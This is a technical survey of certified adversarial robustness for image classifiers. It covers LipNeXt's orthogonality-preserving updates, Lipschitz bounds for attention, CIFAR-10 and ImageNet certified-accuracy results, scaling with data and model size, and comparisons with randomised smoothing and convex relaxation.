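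### LipNeXt: updates that stay orthogonal

In the orthogonal layers described so far, a formula turns free parameters into orthogonal weights, and training has to run this formula, and compute gradients through it, at every step. LipNeXt, from January 2026, has no free parameters behind its orthogonal matrices. It starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. For a matrix X with gradient G, the basic update is:

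1. Compute XᵀG.
2. Keep only its skew-symmetric part, A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. The rest of XᵀG would change the lengths of X's columns or the angles between them.
3. Replace X with X exp(−ηA/2), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is too.

For example, let X be the identity, let G have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let η be 0.1. An ordinary gradient step would give the rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0, 0.9), which are not orthogonal. In LipNeXt's update, A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the new X is a rotation by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees.

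The full algorithm combines this update with Adam, a common optimiser that averages gradients over many steps. The version printed in the paper omits the skew-symmetric step, without which the result would not generally be orthogonal.

Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, so A is usually tiny after scaling. Let E be the scaled matrix. LipNeXt then uses only the first terms of the series:

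| Size of E (square root of the sum of its squared entries) | Approximation of exp(E) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + E + E²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | The same, plus E³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | The same, plus E³/6 and E⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | The full exponential |

Skew orthogonal convolutions use the same series but need up to twelve terms, because they exponentiate the whole weight matrix rather than just a small change to it. LipNeXt's updates add at most five matrix multiplications per step.

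The short series does not produce an exactly orthogonal matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix of size 0.05, the first approximation lengthens vectors by about two parts in ten million. A thousand steps with this error would lengthen them by 0.02%. LipNeXt therefore corrects each matrix at the end of every epoch. It computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. This sets every singular value to 1, as LOT does at each training step. Without the correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

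LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which steadies training by returning halfway to an earlier set of weights every few steps. The ordinary version averages the old and new weights, but the average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For instance, averaging the identity and a quarter turn gives a matrix that shortens every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the small matrices E since the earlier point, halves the sum and applies its exponential to the earlier X. In this example, the result is a rotation by an eighth of a turn. Leaving out Lookahead lowered certified accuracy to 72.4%.

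### Shifts in place of convolutions

These updates work on square matrices. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows a comparable update that acts directly on a convolution's kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore has no learned kernels and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that process one channel at a time, with a stride of 1 and circular padding. Such a convolution preserves the length of every input if and only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. It then only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign.

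On a row of pixels, a convolution can't preserve the length of every input if its kernel has at least two non-zero weights. Suppose the outermost two, a and b, are m pixels apart. Two inputs that each have a single bright pixel, placed m pixels apart, are perpendicular, and a linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles. But the two outputs are copies of the kernel that overlap only where a meets b, so their inner product is ab, which is not zero. The same argument works in two dimensions if we order the kernel's positions row by row and take the first and last non-zero weights.

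This argument requires an image large enough that the copies don't also meet around the edge. For a k × k kernel, 2k − 1 pixels on each side are enough. Hu and colleagues state the theorem without this condition, and their proof has a gap. They show that the squared weights add up to 1 and that the weights add up to 1 or −1, then conclude that only one weight can be non-zero. But the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 satisfy both conditions, and on a row of exactly three pixels this kernel preserves every length. The gap doesn't matter at the image sizes used in practice.

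A LipNeXt block processes an image in five steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all channels. This marks where each pixel is, and it leaves the differences between inputs unchanged.
2. Multiply the channel values at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
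4. Multiply by Rᵀ to undo the first mixing, then by a second orthogonal matrix M.
5. Add a bias and apply the β-Abs activation.

Because R is learned, training determines which combinations of channels move. Steps 2 to 4 still amount to an orthogonal convolution with a plus-shaped kernel, made of partial shifts as in BCOP, but LipNeXt does not have to build or apply such a kernel.

Without any shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6%, since the network could no longer combine neighbouring pixels before the final pooling. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this loses information about where features were. The better type of padding depended on whether the network used position numbers. Circular padding did better with them (73.2% compared with 72.6%), but zero padding did slightly better without them (72.4% compared with 72.1%),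 probably because the zeros mark the image's edges.

The block has no skip connection. Skip connections mainly serve to preserve the gradient's length, and the block's orthogonal matrices and shifts already do that. With a fixed width of 2,048 channels, Hu and colleagues varied the depth on 400 ImageNet classes and certified at radius 1. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then stayed level at 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best. So the bound no longer stops networks from getting deeper, but depth beyond a few dozen blocks adds little certified accuracy.

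The simple operations also make large networks practical. On eight H100 graphics processors, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, while a network of block reflectors with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas LiResNet's calculations sometimes overflowed at that precision and the block reflectors need complex numbers for their Fourier transforms.

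### Why attention has no global bound

Transformers, which are used in language models and many image classifiers, rely on attention. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one as a vector called a token. Attention multiplies the tokens by a learned matrix, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. The weights come from a softmax over scores, and each score is essentially a product of two tokens. A change in one token therefore changes the weights, and the effect on the output grows with the size of the other tokens.

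Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs, as an example with three tokens shows. The tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all the learned matrices equal 1. The first token's scores are its products with 0, s and −s. All three scores are zero, so its output is the plain average of the tokens, 0. If the first token changes slightly, its output changes at a rate of 1/3 + 2s²/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

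Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. Luo and colleagues review several bounds on this constant. All of them grow with the size of the input, and most also grow explicitly with the number of tokens. One of the tighter bounds, by Castin and colleagues, is about 54 for a single layer with 196 tokens, if the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and the relevant weight matrices have norm 1. Multiplying this bound over twelve such layers gives more than 10²⁰, which is far too large for a useful certificate.

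Brau and colleagues describe three attempts to make transformers Lipschitz:

- Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the product in the score with minus the squared distance between the two transformed tokens. Distant tokens then get almost no weight. In the example with three tokens, the rate is about 1.4 for s = 1 and 1.0 for s = 10. This attention has a global bound, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows.
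- Dasoulas and colleagues (2021) kept the product but rescaled the scores during training to limit their size.
- LipsFormer (2023) replaced every part of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz bound. It computes scores from the angle between tokens, so their length no longer matters, and puts weights on its skip connections. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by the spread of its own values and so has an unlimited slope when that spread is close to zero. LipsFormer only subtracts the mean.

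These designs have mainly served to stabilize training. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Like a transformer, LipNeXt mixes information across positions and then across channels, but its shifts move values by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the input.

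## What certified accuracy has been reached, and what raised it?

At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, the best certified accuracy has risen from 38.1% with the 2018 method to 73.2% in 2026. With generated images added to the training data, the best is 81.7%. Researchers changed the loss, the activation, the layers, the network's size and the amount of data, often several of these in one paper, so it is hard to tell from the scores alone what caused the rise, but a few controlled experiments give a rough idea.

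### CIFAR-10 scores since 2018

The first row comes from the 2020 rerun of the 2018 method. The number of weights is in millions, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Method | Weights | Generated data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Lipschitz-margin training | – | No | 63.1% | 38.1% | – |
| 2020 | Box constraint propagation (BCP) | – | No | 65.7% | 51.3% | – |
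| 2021 | GloRo Net | – | No | 77.0% | 58.4% | – |
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| 2021 | Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) | 27 | No | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| 2021 | CPL | 236 | No | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 | No | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| 2023 | SLL | 236 | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83 | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
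| 2025 | BRONet (block reflectors) | 68 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, larger | 256 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 2024 | LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83 | Yes | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, largest | 512 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Hu and colleagues list the figures from the Cayley row onwards in their ICLR 2026 paper on LipNeXt. LipNeXt is the newest design covered in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues.

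The rows differ in network, training data and tuning, and some of the figures come from reruns by competitors. For example, Trockman and Kolter's own paper gives 59.2% for Cayley layers on a small network. The 61.4% in the table probably comes from Meunier and colleagues, who retrained the best Cayley network for comparison. For SLL, Araujo and colleagues first reported 65.8% at 36/255 and 51.3% at 108/255. The lower figures in the table presumably reflect the correction of a coding mistake that they announced in 2023.

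On Tiny ImageNet, the ranking of LiResNet and BRONet depends on the source. The LipNeXt paper reports 26.2% for LiResNet and 29.0% for BRONet, but the 2023 LiResNet paper reports 30.0% for an earlier version of LiResNet.

Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that have a certificate. This share was 60% for the 2018 method, 76% for the GloRo Net, 87% for BRONet and 86% for the larger LipNeXt. So LipNeXt's lead over BRONet comes entirely from classifying more images correctly.

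### The ranking depends on the radius

Among networks trained without generated data, AOL certifies 49.0% and SLL 47.1% at a radius of 108/255, three times the usual one. Both are ahead of the smaller LipNeXt (45.9%) and the larger one (43.3%), though the LipNeXt paper mentions only AOL as an exception to LipNeXt's lead. At 72/255, the two LipNeXt networks lead with 59.2% and 58.8%, against 56.4% for AOL.

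AOL leads at the large radius, but its clean accuracy is ten points below that of the smaller LipNeXt. Much of this difference probably comes from the loss, because Prach and Lampert used a training radius of 1, about seven times 36/255, which improves certified accuracy at large test radii but lowers clean accuracy. To compare the designs themselves, researchers would have to retune every network for every radius.

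### How much do the layers matter?

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) compared seven types of layer in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, using the same convolutional architecture, loss and optimiser for each. They trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They tried up to four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million weights, and chose the learning rate and weight decay for each setting from 16 trial runs.

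Fixing the training time instead of the number of epochs puts slow layers at a disadvantage. In two hours, a medium-sized network could complete 522 epochs with CPL layers but only 11 with LOT. The team left out Sandwich layers because their gradients almost vanished, shrinking from 0.18 at the last linear layer to 0.0000003 at the first convolution.

Lai and colleagues made a different comparison in 2025. They swapped the layers in the main part of one architecture and trained every version with generated data. The versions had between 59 and 83 million weights. The next table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 in both experiments, using the best network size for each layer in the equal-time one:

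| Layer | Equal time: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette | Layer swap: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% | 78.2% | 48.9% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% | – | – |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – | 76.4% | 47.6% |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 47.6% |
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% | – | – |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% | – | – |
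| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% | 77.7% | 48.7% |
| Block reflectors | – | – | – | – | 78.3% | 49.1% |
| Penalised bound, as in LiResNet | – | – | – | – | 78.1% | 48.9% |
| Cholesky | – | – | – | – | 76.6% | 47.4% |

(Imagenette is a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes.)

On CIFAR-10, the best and worst layers are 5.2 points apart in the equal-time experiment and 1.9 points apart in the layer swap. Cayley comes last under equal time but beats LOT by more than a point in the layer swap, where training time was not the limit. Block reflectors come first in the swap, but their 0.1-point lead over SOC is too small to mean much.

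Prach and colleagues suggest that how layers are initialized explains part of the ranking. CPL, SLL and SOC layers, which contain a skip connection, can start close to the identity, as can AOL and LOT layers. The BCOP and Cayley layers in this experiment did not. The team thinks that alternating MinMax with layers far from the identity makes the outputs for different images more alike. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results fairly well but the Tiny ImageNet results less well, since SLL does worse there than AOL, LOT and even Cayley.

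They found no evidence for two other explanations. AOL, CPL and SLL layers can shrink gradients, but as a group they did no worse than orthogonal layers. Slow layers did not consistently do worse either, since SOC and LOT are both slow and among the best. They recommend CPL for general use because it comes close to the best accuracy with much less computation than SOC.

In the first table, BRONet certifies 9 points more than the 2021 Cayley network. In these experiments, however, block reflectors beat Cayley layers by only 0.6 points within the same modern architecture, so most of the 9 points must come from the rest of the network, the loss and the training procedure.

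### Adding generated images

Generated data makes a larger difference than the choice of layer. For three networks in the LipNeXt paper, we can compare the figures without and with it:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 81.0% → 86.7% | 69.8% → 78.1% | 56.3% → 67.0% | 42.9% → 54.2% |
| BRONet | 81.6% → 87.2% | 70.6% → 78.3% | 57.2% → 67.4% | 42.5% → 54.5% |
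| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% → 88.2% | 73.2% → 79.2% | 58.8% → 68.0% | 43.3% → 54.9% |

With generated data, certified accuracy rises by 6 to 8 points at 36/255 and by 11 to 12 points at 108/255. Some training settings may have changed along with the data, but the gains are large and consistent. The gap between architectures also narrows. LipNeXt's lead over BRONet at 36/255 shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.9, although this LipNeXt has nearly four times as many weights.

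The tutorial by Brau and colleagues also cites a 2024 study by Altstidl and colleagues, in which certified accuracy kept rising as the number of generated images grew. The tutorial puts the gain in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* at up to 8 points.

Hu, Leino and their co-authors generated a million images for that paper with a diffusion model and filtered them with a network trained on 940 million images. LipNeXt uses the same generated images. The 81.7% in the first table therefore benefits indirectly from many images from outside CIFAR-10, and it shouldn't be compared directly with scores reached using only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

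### Five points for each doubling

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) measured the effect of real data by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The number of epochs doubled each time the number of images was halved, so every network trained with the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points.

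This can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On MNIST, which is easier, the curve was already flattening. On CIFAR-100 it was almost flat at the low end, where there were too few images to learn much. The results on the three datasets looked like parts of one S-shaped curve.

Extra computation helped much less than extra data. With the dataset fixed, longer training raised certified accuracy at first, but each doubling of the number of epochs helped less than the one before. After long training, fully connected networks did about as well as convolutional ones. Convolutions have a large advantage in ordinary image classification because they assume that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, but that assumption seems to help certified networks much less.

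Generated images raise certified accuracy less than the rule for real images would suggest. Adding a million images to 50,000 is about 4.4 doublings, which would bring 22 points at 5 points each, but the networks in the table above gained only 6 to 8. Prach and Lampert found that networks of fixed size gained less and less from generated images, and they suspect that lower image quality is part of the reason. Their own networks needed to grow along with the data.

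Methods without certificates have the same problem. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack, in a different threat model. A scaling law fitted to such networks predicts a limit of about 90%. By the same estimate, closing the gap would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the existing network.

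### Why robust classifiers need more data

Prach and Lampert proved that a robust classifier can exist and still be practically impossible to learn, even when an accurate one is easy to find. Their construction works for a training set of any size. For 50,000 examples, it goes as follows:

1. Each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each 1 or −1, chosen at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations.
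2. An arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to every combination.
3. The last coordinate is a tiny number δ for one label and −δ for the other.

An ordinary classifier can always be right by using only the sign of the last coordinate. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of length δ, so a robust classifier must give the correct label for each combination of 1s and −1s. Such a classifier exists, and it withstands any change shorter than 1, because changes that short can't turn a 1 into a −1. However, the training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations and gives no information about the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, the learned classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%.

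Photographs are not as arbitrary as this, so Prach and Lampert checked whether CIFAR-10 has anything in common with the construction. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then removed some of the components and trained networks on what was left:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean | 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 |
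|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classified 85% of the test images correctly. Like the tiny last coordinate, they carry a lot of information about the label, but the images differ so little along them that a small perturbation can erase it. The certified network therefore has to rely on components with more variance. The largest 16 don't generalise well, so it needs the ones in the middle, as the third row shows.

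This is evidence that certified classification of CIFAR-10 is a harder learning problem than ordinary classification. It doesn't show that the problem is nearly as hard as the construction. But covering the space of images with examples is infeasible. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between CIFAR-10 images that a dataset would need at least 10³¹ images before a typical test image had a neighbour at a distance close to 1.

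### Is the network or the data the limit?

Low certified accuracy could also mean that 1-Lipschitz networks are too weak to fit the images robustly. Prach and Lampert tested this by training for 3,000 epochs with a target radius of 1 and no data augmentation. A fully connected AOL network certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at radius 1, but it did much worse on test images at every radius.

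They also built one network that could be trained for either clean or certified accuracy by changing a single setting in the loss. One value gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy, and another gave 76.8% and 61.7%. So the architecture can generalise, and similar architectures can fit the training images robustly, but nobody has achieved both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy on new images.

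*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* argues instead that the best certified networks tend to underfit and need more capacity. The two findings are compatible, because fitting 50,000 unaltered images over 3,000 epochs is easier than fitting randomly cropped and flipped images, a million generated ones, or a dataset with many more classes. Prach and Lampert themselves expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

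The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Going from 64 to 256 million weights without generated data changed the scores as follows:

| Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |

When Hu and colleagues made the network even larger, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps widening its margins on the training images while its margins on new images level off or shrink. In the table, the effect appears only on CIFAR-10 and only at the larger radii. CIFAR-100 has as many training images, so the network size at which overfitting begins must depend on the task as well as on the number of images.

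With generated training data, increasing model size helped again. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.2% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%. Certified accuracy at the two larger radii rose by less than one percentage point.

In the corresponding CIFAR-100 result, certified accuracy at 36/255 rises from 51.2% to 55.2%, while clean accuracy rises by only 1.5 points and certified accuracy at 72/255 by 0.7. Every other network in that comparison loses 10 to 13 points with each step in radius, but this one loses 8 and then 16. The 55.2% may be a mistake, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

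### ImageNet

ImageNet has many more training images than CIFAR-10, but also a thousand classes. The radii cover even smaller changes to each pixel than they do on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale, and one of length 36/255 changes each value by less than a tenth of a step.

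| Network | Weights | Generated data | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
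| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so clean accuracy appears twice. They put the improvement over earlier work at 3 points at 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. But the best BRONet, trained with generated data, is only half a point behind at 36/255 with 1/23 as many weights. On ImageNet too, more data can give much of the improvement that a larger network gives.

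The improvement at radius 1 is much larger, though the comparison involves only one earlier network. LipNeXt's training radius rose to 1.5 times the test radius, rather than twice as in LiResNet's recipe. The smaller training radius may explain part of LipNeXt's 22-point lead in clean accuracy. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies only about half of its correct predictions, compared with three quarters for LiResNet.

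To see how size affects the result, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with 32 blocks and different widths on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and certified them at radius 1:

| Width (channels) | Approximate weights | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
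| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the number of weights adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and the gains don't shrink over this range. This is the clearest evidence that certified networks still benefit from size when they have enough data.

Extra depth helps less than extra width. Widening a network with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels to four times its size raises certified accuracy from 26.2% to 30.0%. The gain from depth is uncertain, because the network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels certifies 26.8% in the depth series described earlier but 28.9% in the paper's comparison of networks with a billion weights. This two-point gap between results for the same configuration is as large as the gain from doubling the weights, so small differences in these tables deserve little trust.

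On all thousand ImageNet classes, enlarging LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1, and doubled the training time per epoch. If every further doubling added 1.3 points, certifying 30% of ImageNet at radius 1 would take about 128 billion weights. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated ImageNet images, and they leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

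## How do these certificates compare with other guarantees?

The best Lipschitz network certifies 22.4% of ImageNet test images at radius 1. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for l2 certificates, certifies well over half, but it runs the network thousands of times per image and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Both kinds of l2 certificate guarantee very little against perturbations that are limited separately for each pixel.

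### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing works with any classifier, without modifying it, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the class that wins most often. Suppose that over all possible noise the winning class has probability p_a and the runner-up p_b. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer cannot change within

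radius = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

With two classes, the formula has a geometric explanation. Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The winning class loses votes fastest if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. If 90% of the cloud lies on the winning side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, so the image has to move 1.28σ before half the cloud has crossed.

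The same argument shows that moving the image by ‖δ‖ changes Φ⁻¹(p_a) by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so each class score, once rescaled by Φ⁻¹, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This is a special case of a theorem by Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*. The margin between two rescaled scores changes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by this rate gives exactly the smoothing radius. Smoothing therefore also produces a margin certificate, but it controls the slope by averaging over noise instead of restricting the weights.

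The rescaling matters for large radii. The raw probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.80 for σ = 0.5. Using them directly gives a radius of 0.50 in the example, and never more than 0.63, even for a unanimous vote.

### Sampling and its price

Nobody can compute p_a exactly for a deep network, so smoothing estimates it. A common procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class and 10,000 more to find a lower bound on p_a. The usual settings allow a 0.1% chance that this bound, and therefore the radius, is too large. Hu and colleagues consider even that chance too high for security-critical uses.

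Larger radii also require more samples, because a finite sample can't show that p_a is exactly 1. With a 0.1% chance of error, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 2σ with about 300 samples, 3σ with about 5,100 and 4σ with about 218,000. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples on MNIST. It certifies over 90% of digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1, since a unanimous vote certifies only 0.80. More noise would raise this limit but make the images harder to classify.

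Researchers therefore often test smoothing on small subsets of images. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 250 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network near the image, and reports that this makes certification nearly ten times faster.

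### Convex relaxation and certification times

A verifier can calculate what a network might output for every allowed perturbation instead of bounding the network's slope. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so practical verifiers solve an easier problem that may fail to certify a safe prediction but never certifies an unsafe one. Convex relaxation replaces each ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, ReLU turns an input of 1 into exactly 1, but the relaxation allows any value from 1 to 1.5. If the true class still scores highest at the worst point the relaxation allows, the prediction is safe.

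Leino and colleagues timed four methods in 2021 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the same network design and a radius of 36/255:

| Method | Whole test set | Per image | Memory per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net | 0.4 s | 0.04 ms | 1.8 MB | 58.4% |
| Box constraint propagation (BCP) | 5.8 s | 0.6 ms | 19.1 MB | 51.3% |
| Convex relaxation | 2,516 s | 0.25 s | 1,438 MB | 50.9% |
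| Randomised smoothing | 36,846 s | 3.7 s | 19.8 MB | 64.2% |

The relaxation ran on a different graphics card, but that can't account for a factor of 6,000. It also took 517 seconds per epoch to train, compared with 7 for the GloRo Net, and ran out of memory on Tiny ImageNet. Smoothing only requires adding noise to the images during training, but it took more than ten hours to certify the test set.

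### Certified accuracy at equal radii

In that comparison, smoothing certified about six points more than the GloRo Net. Lipschitz networks have since passed 64.2%, but smoothing has improved too. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so researchers first trained them on images with added noise and later put a denoiser in front of the classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser and ran it for a single step.

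Hedayatnia and colleagues found that this step misjudges the noise and leaves images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, then train the classifier on the result. At radius 1, they certify the largest share of images on both datasets:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 46.6% |
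| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Delattre and colleagues | – | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small AOL network, Prach and Lampert | 59.8% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Delattre and colleagues | – | 53.9% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 64% on ImageNet comes from only 100 images, so it could easily be off by nine points, but it is 42 points above LipNeXt's result. Even at radius 3, the same method certifies 29%. A likely reason for the gap is that smoothing can reuse powerful pretrained networks, whereas LipNeXt had to be trained under the Lipschitz constraint from the start. Network size doesn't explain it, because LipNeXt has two billion weights and the denoiser and classifier have about 640 million together.

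On CIFAR-10, the comparison at radius 1 is less fair because the AOL network is small and dates from 2022, and Hu and colleagues give no figure for LipNeXt at this radius. At radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% of 500 test images. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42, and it can't certify more at 0.5 because certified accuracy can't rise with the radius.

It isn't clear whether LipNeXt or the smoothing method of Delattre and colleagues has higher certified accuracy at the usual radius of 0.14. The largest LipNeXt reaches 81.7%. The smoothing method has 88.5% clean accuracy and certifies 76.2% at radius 0.25, so its score at 0.14 is between 76.2% and 88.5%.

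### Combining the two

Delattre and colleagues also smoothed a network with a known Lipschitz constant, L. The weights limit the slope of the network's class scores to L, and the noise limits the slope of the averaged scores to r/(σ√π), where r is the sum of the scores (1 for ordinary probabilities). Combining the two limits gives a tighter one than either alone. When they are equal, the combined limit is 79% as large, so the same margin certifies a radius about 26% larger.

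They tested this on a Sandwich network with L = 5, using 10,000 samples per image from CIFAR-10:

| Certificate | Radius 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound alone | 40.0% | 27.2% | 9.2% | 0.004 s |
| Smoothing alone | 47.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 0.9 s |
| Both | 52.6% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 0.9 s |

The smoothing rows use the weaker formula without Φ⁻¹, and all the scores are far below the best for either method. The experiment shows that the benefits of the two kinds of control add together, but the combined method has smoothing's running time and chance of error.

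A small Lipschitz constant also makes sampling more efficient, since scores that change slowly vary less across noisy copies. Hard votes vary more than softer scores such as probabilities, but they give larger margins. The same paper therefore tries several ways of turning logits into scores, keeps the one with the largest radius on a first sample, and certifies with a fresh sample. This raised the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' pretrained networks at radius 1 from 29.9% to 32.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.6% to 53.9% on ImageNet.

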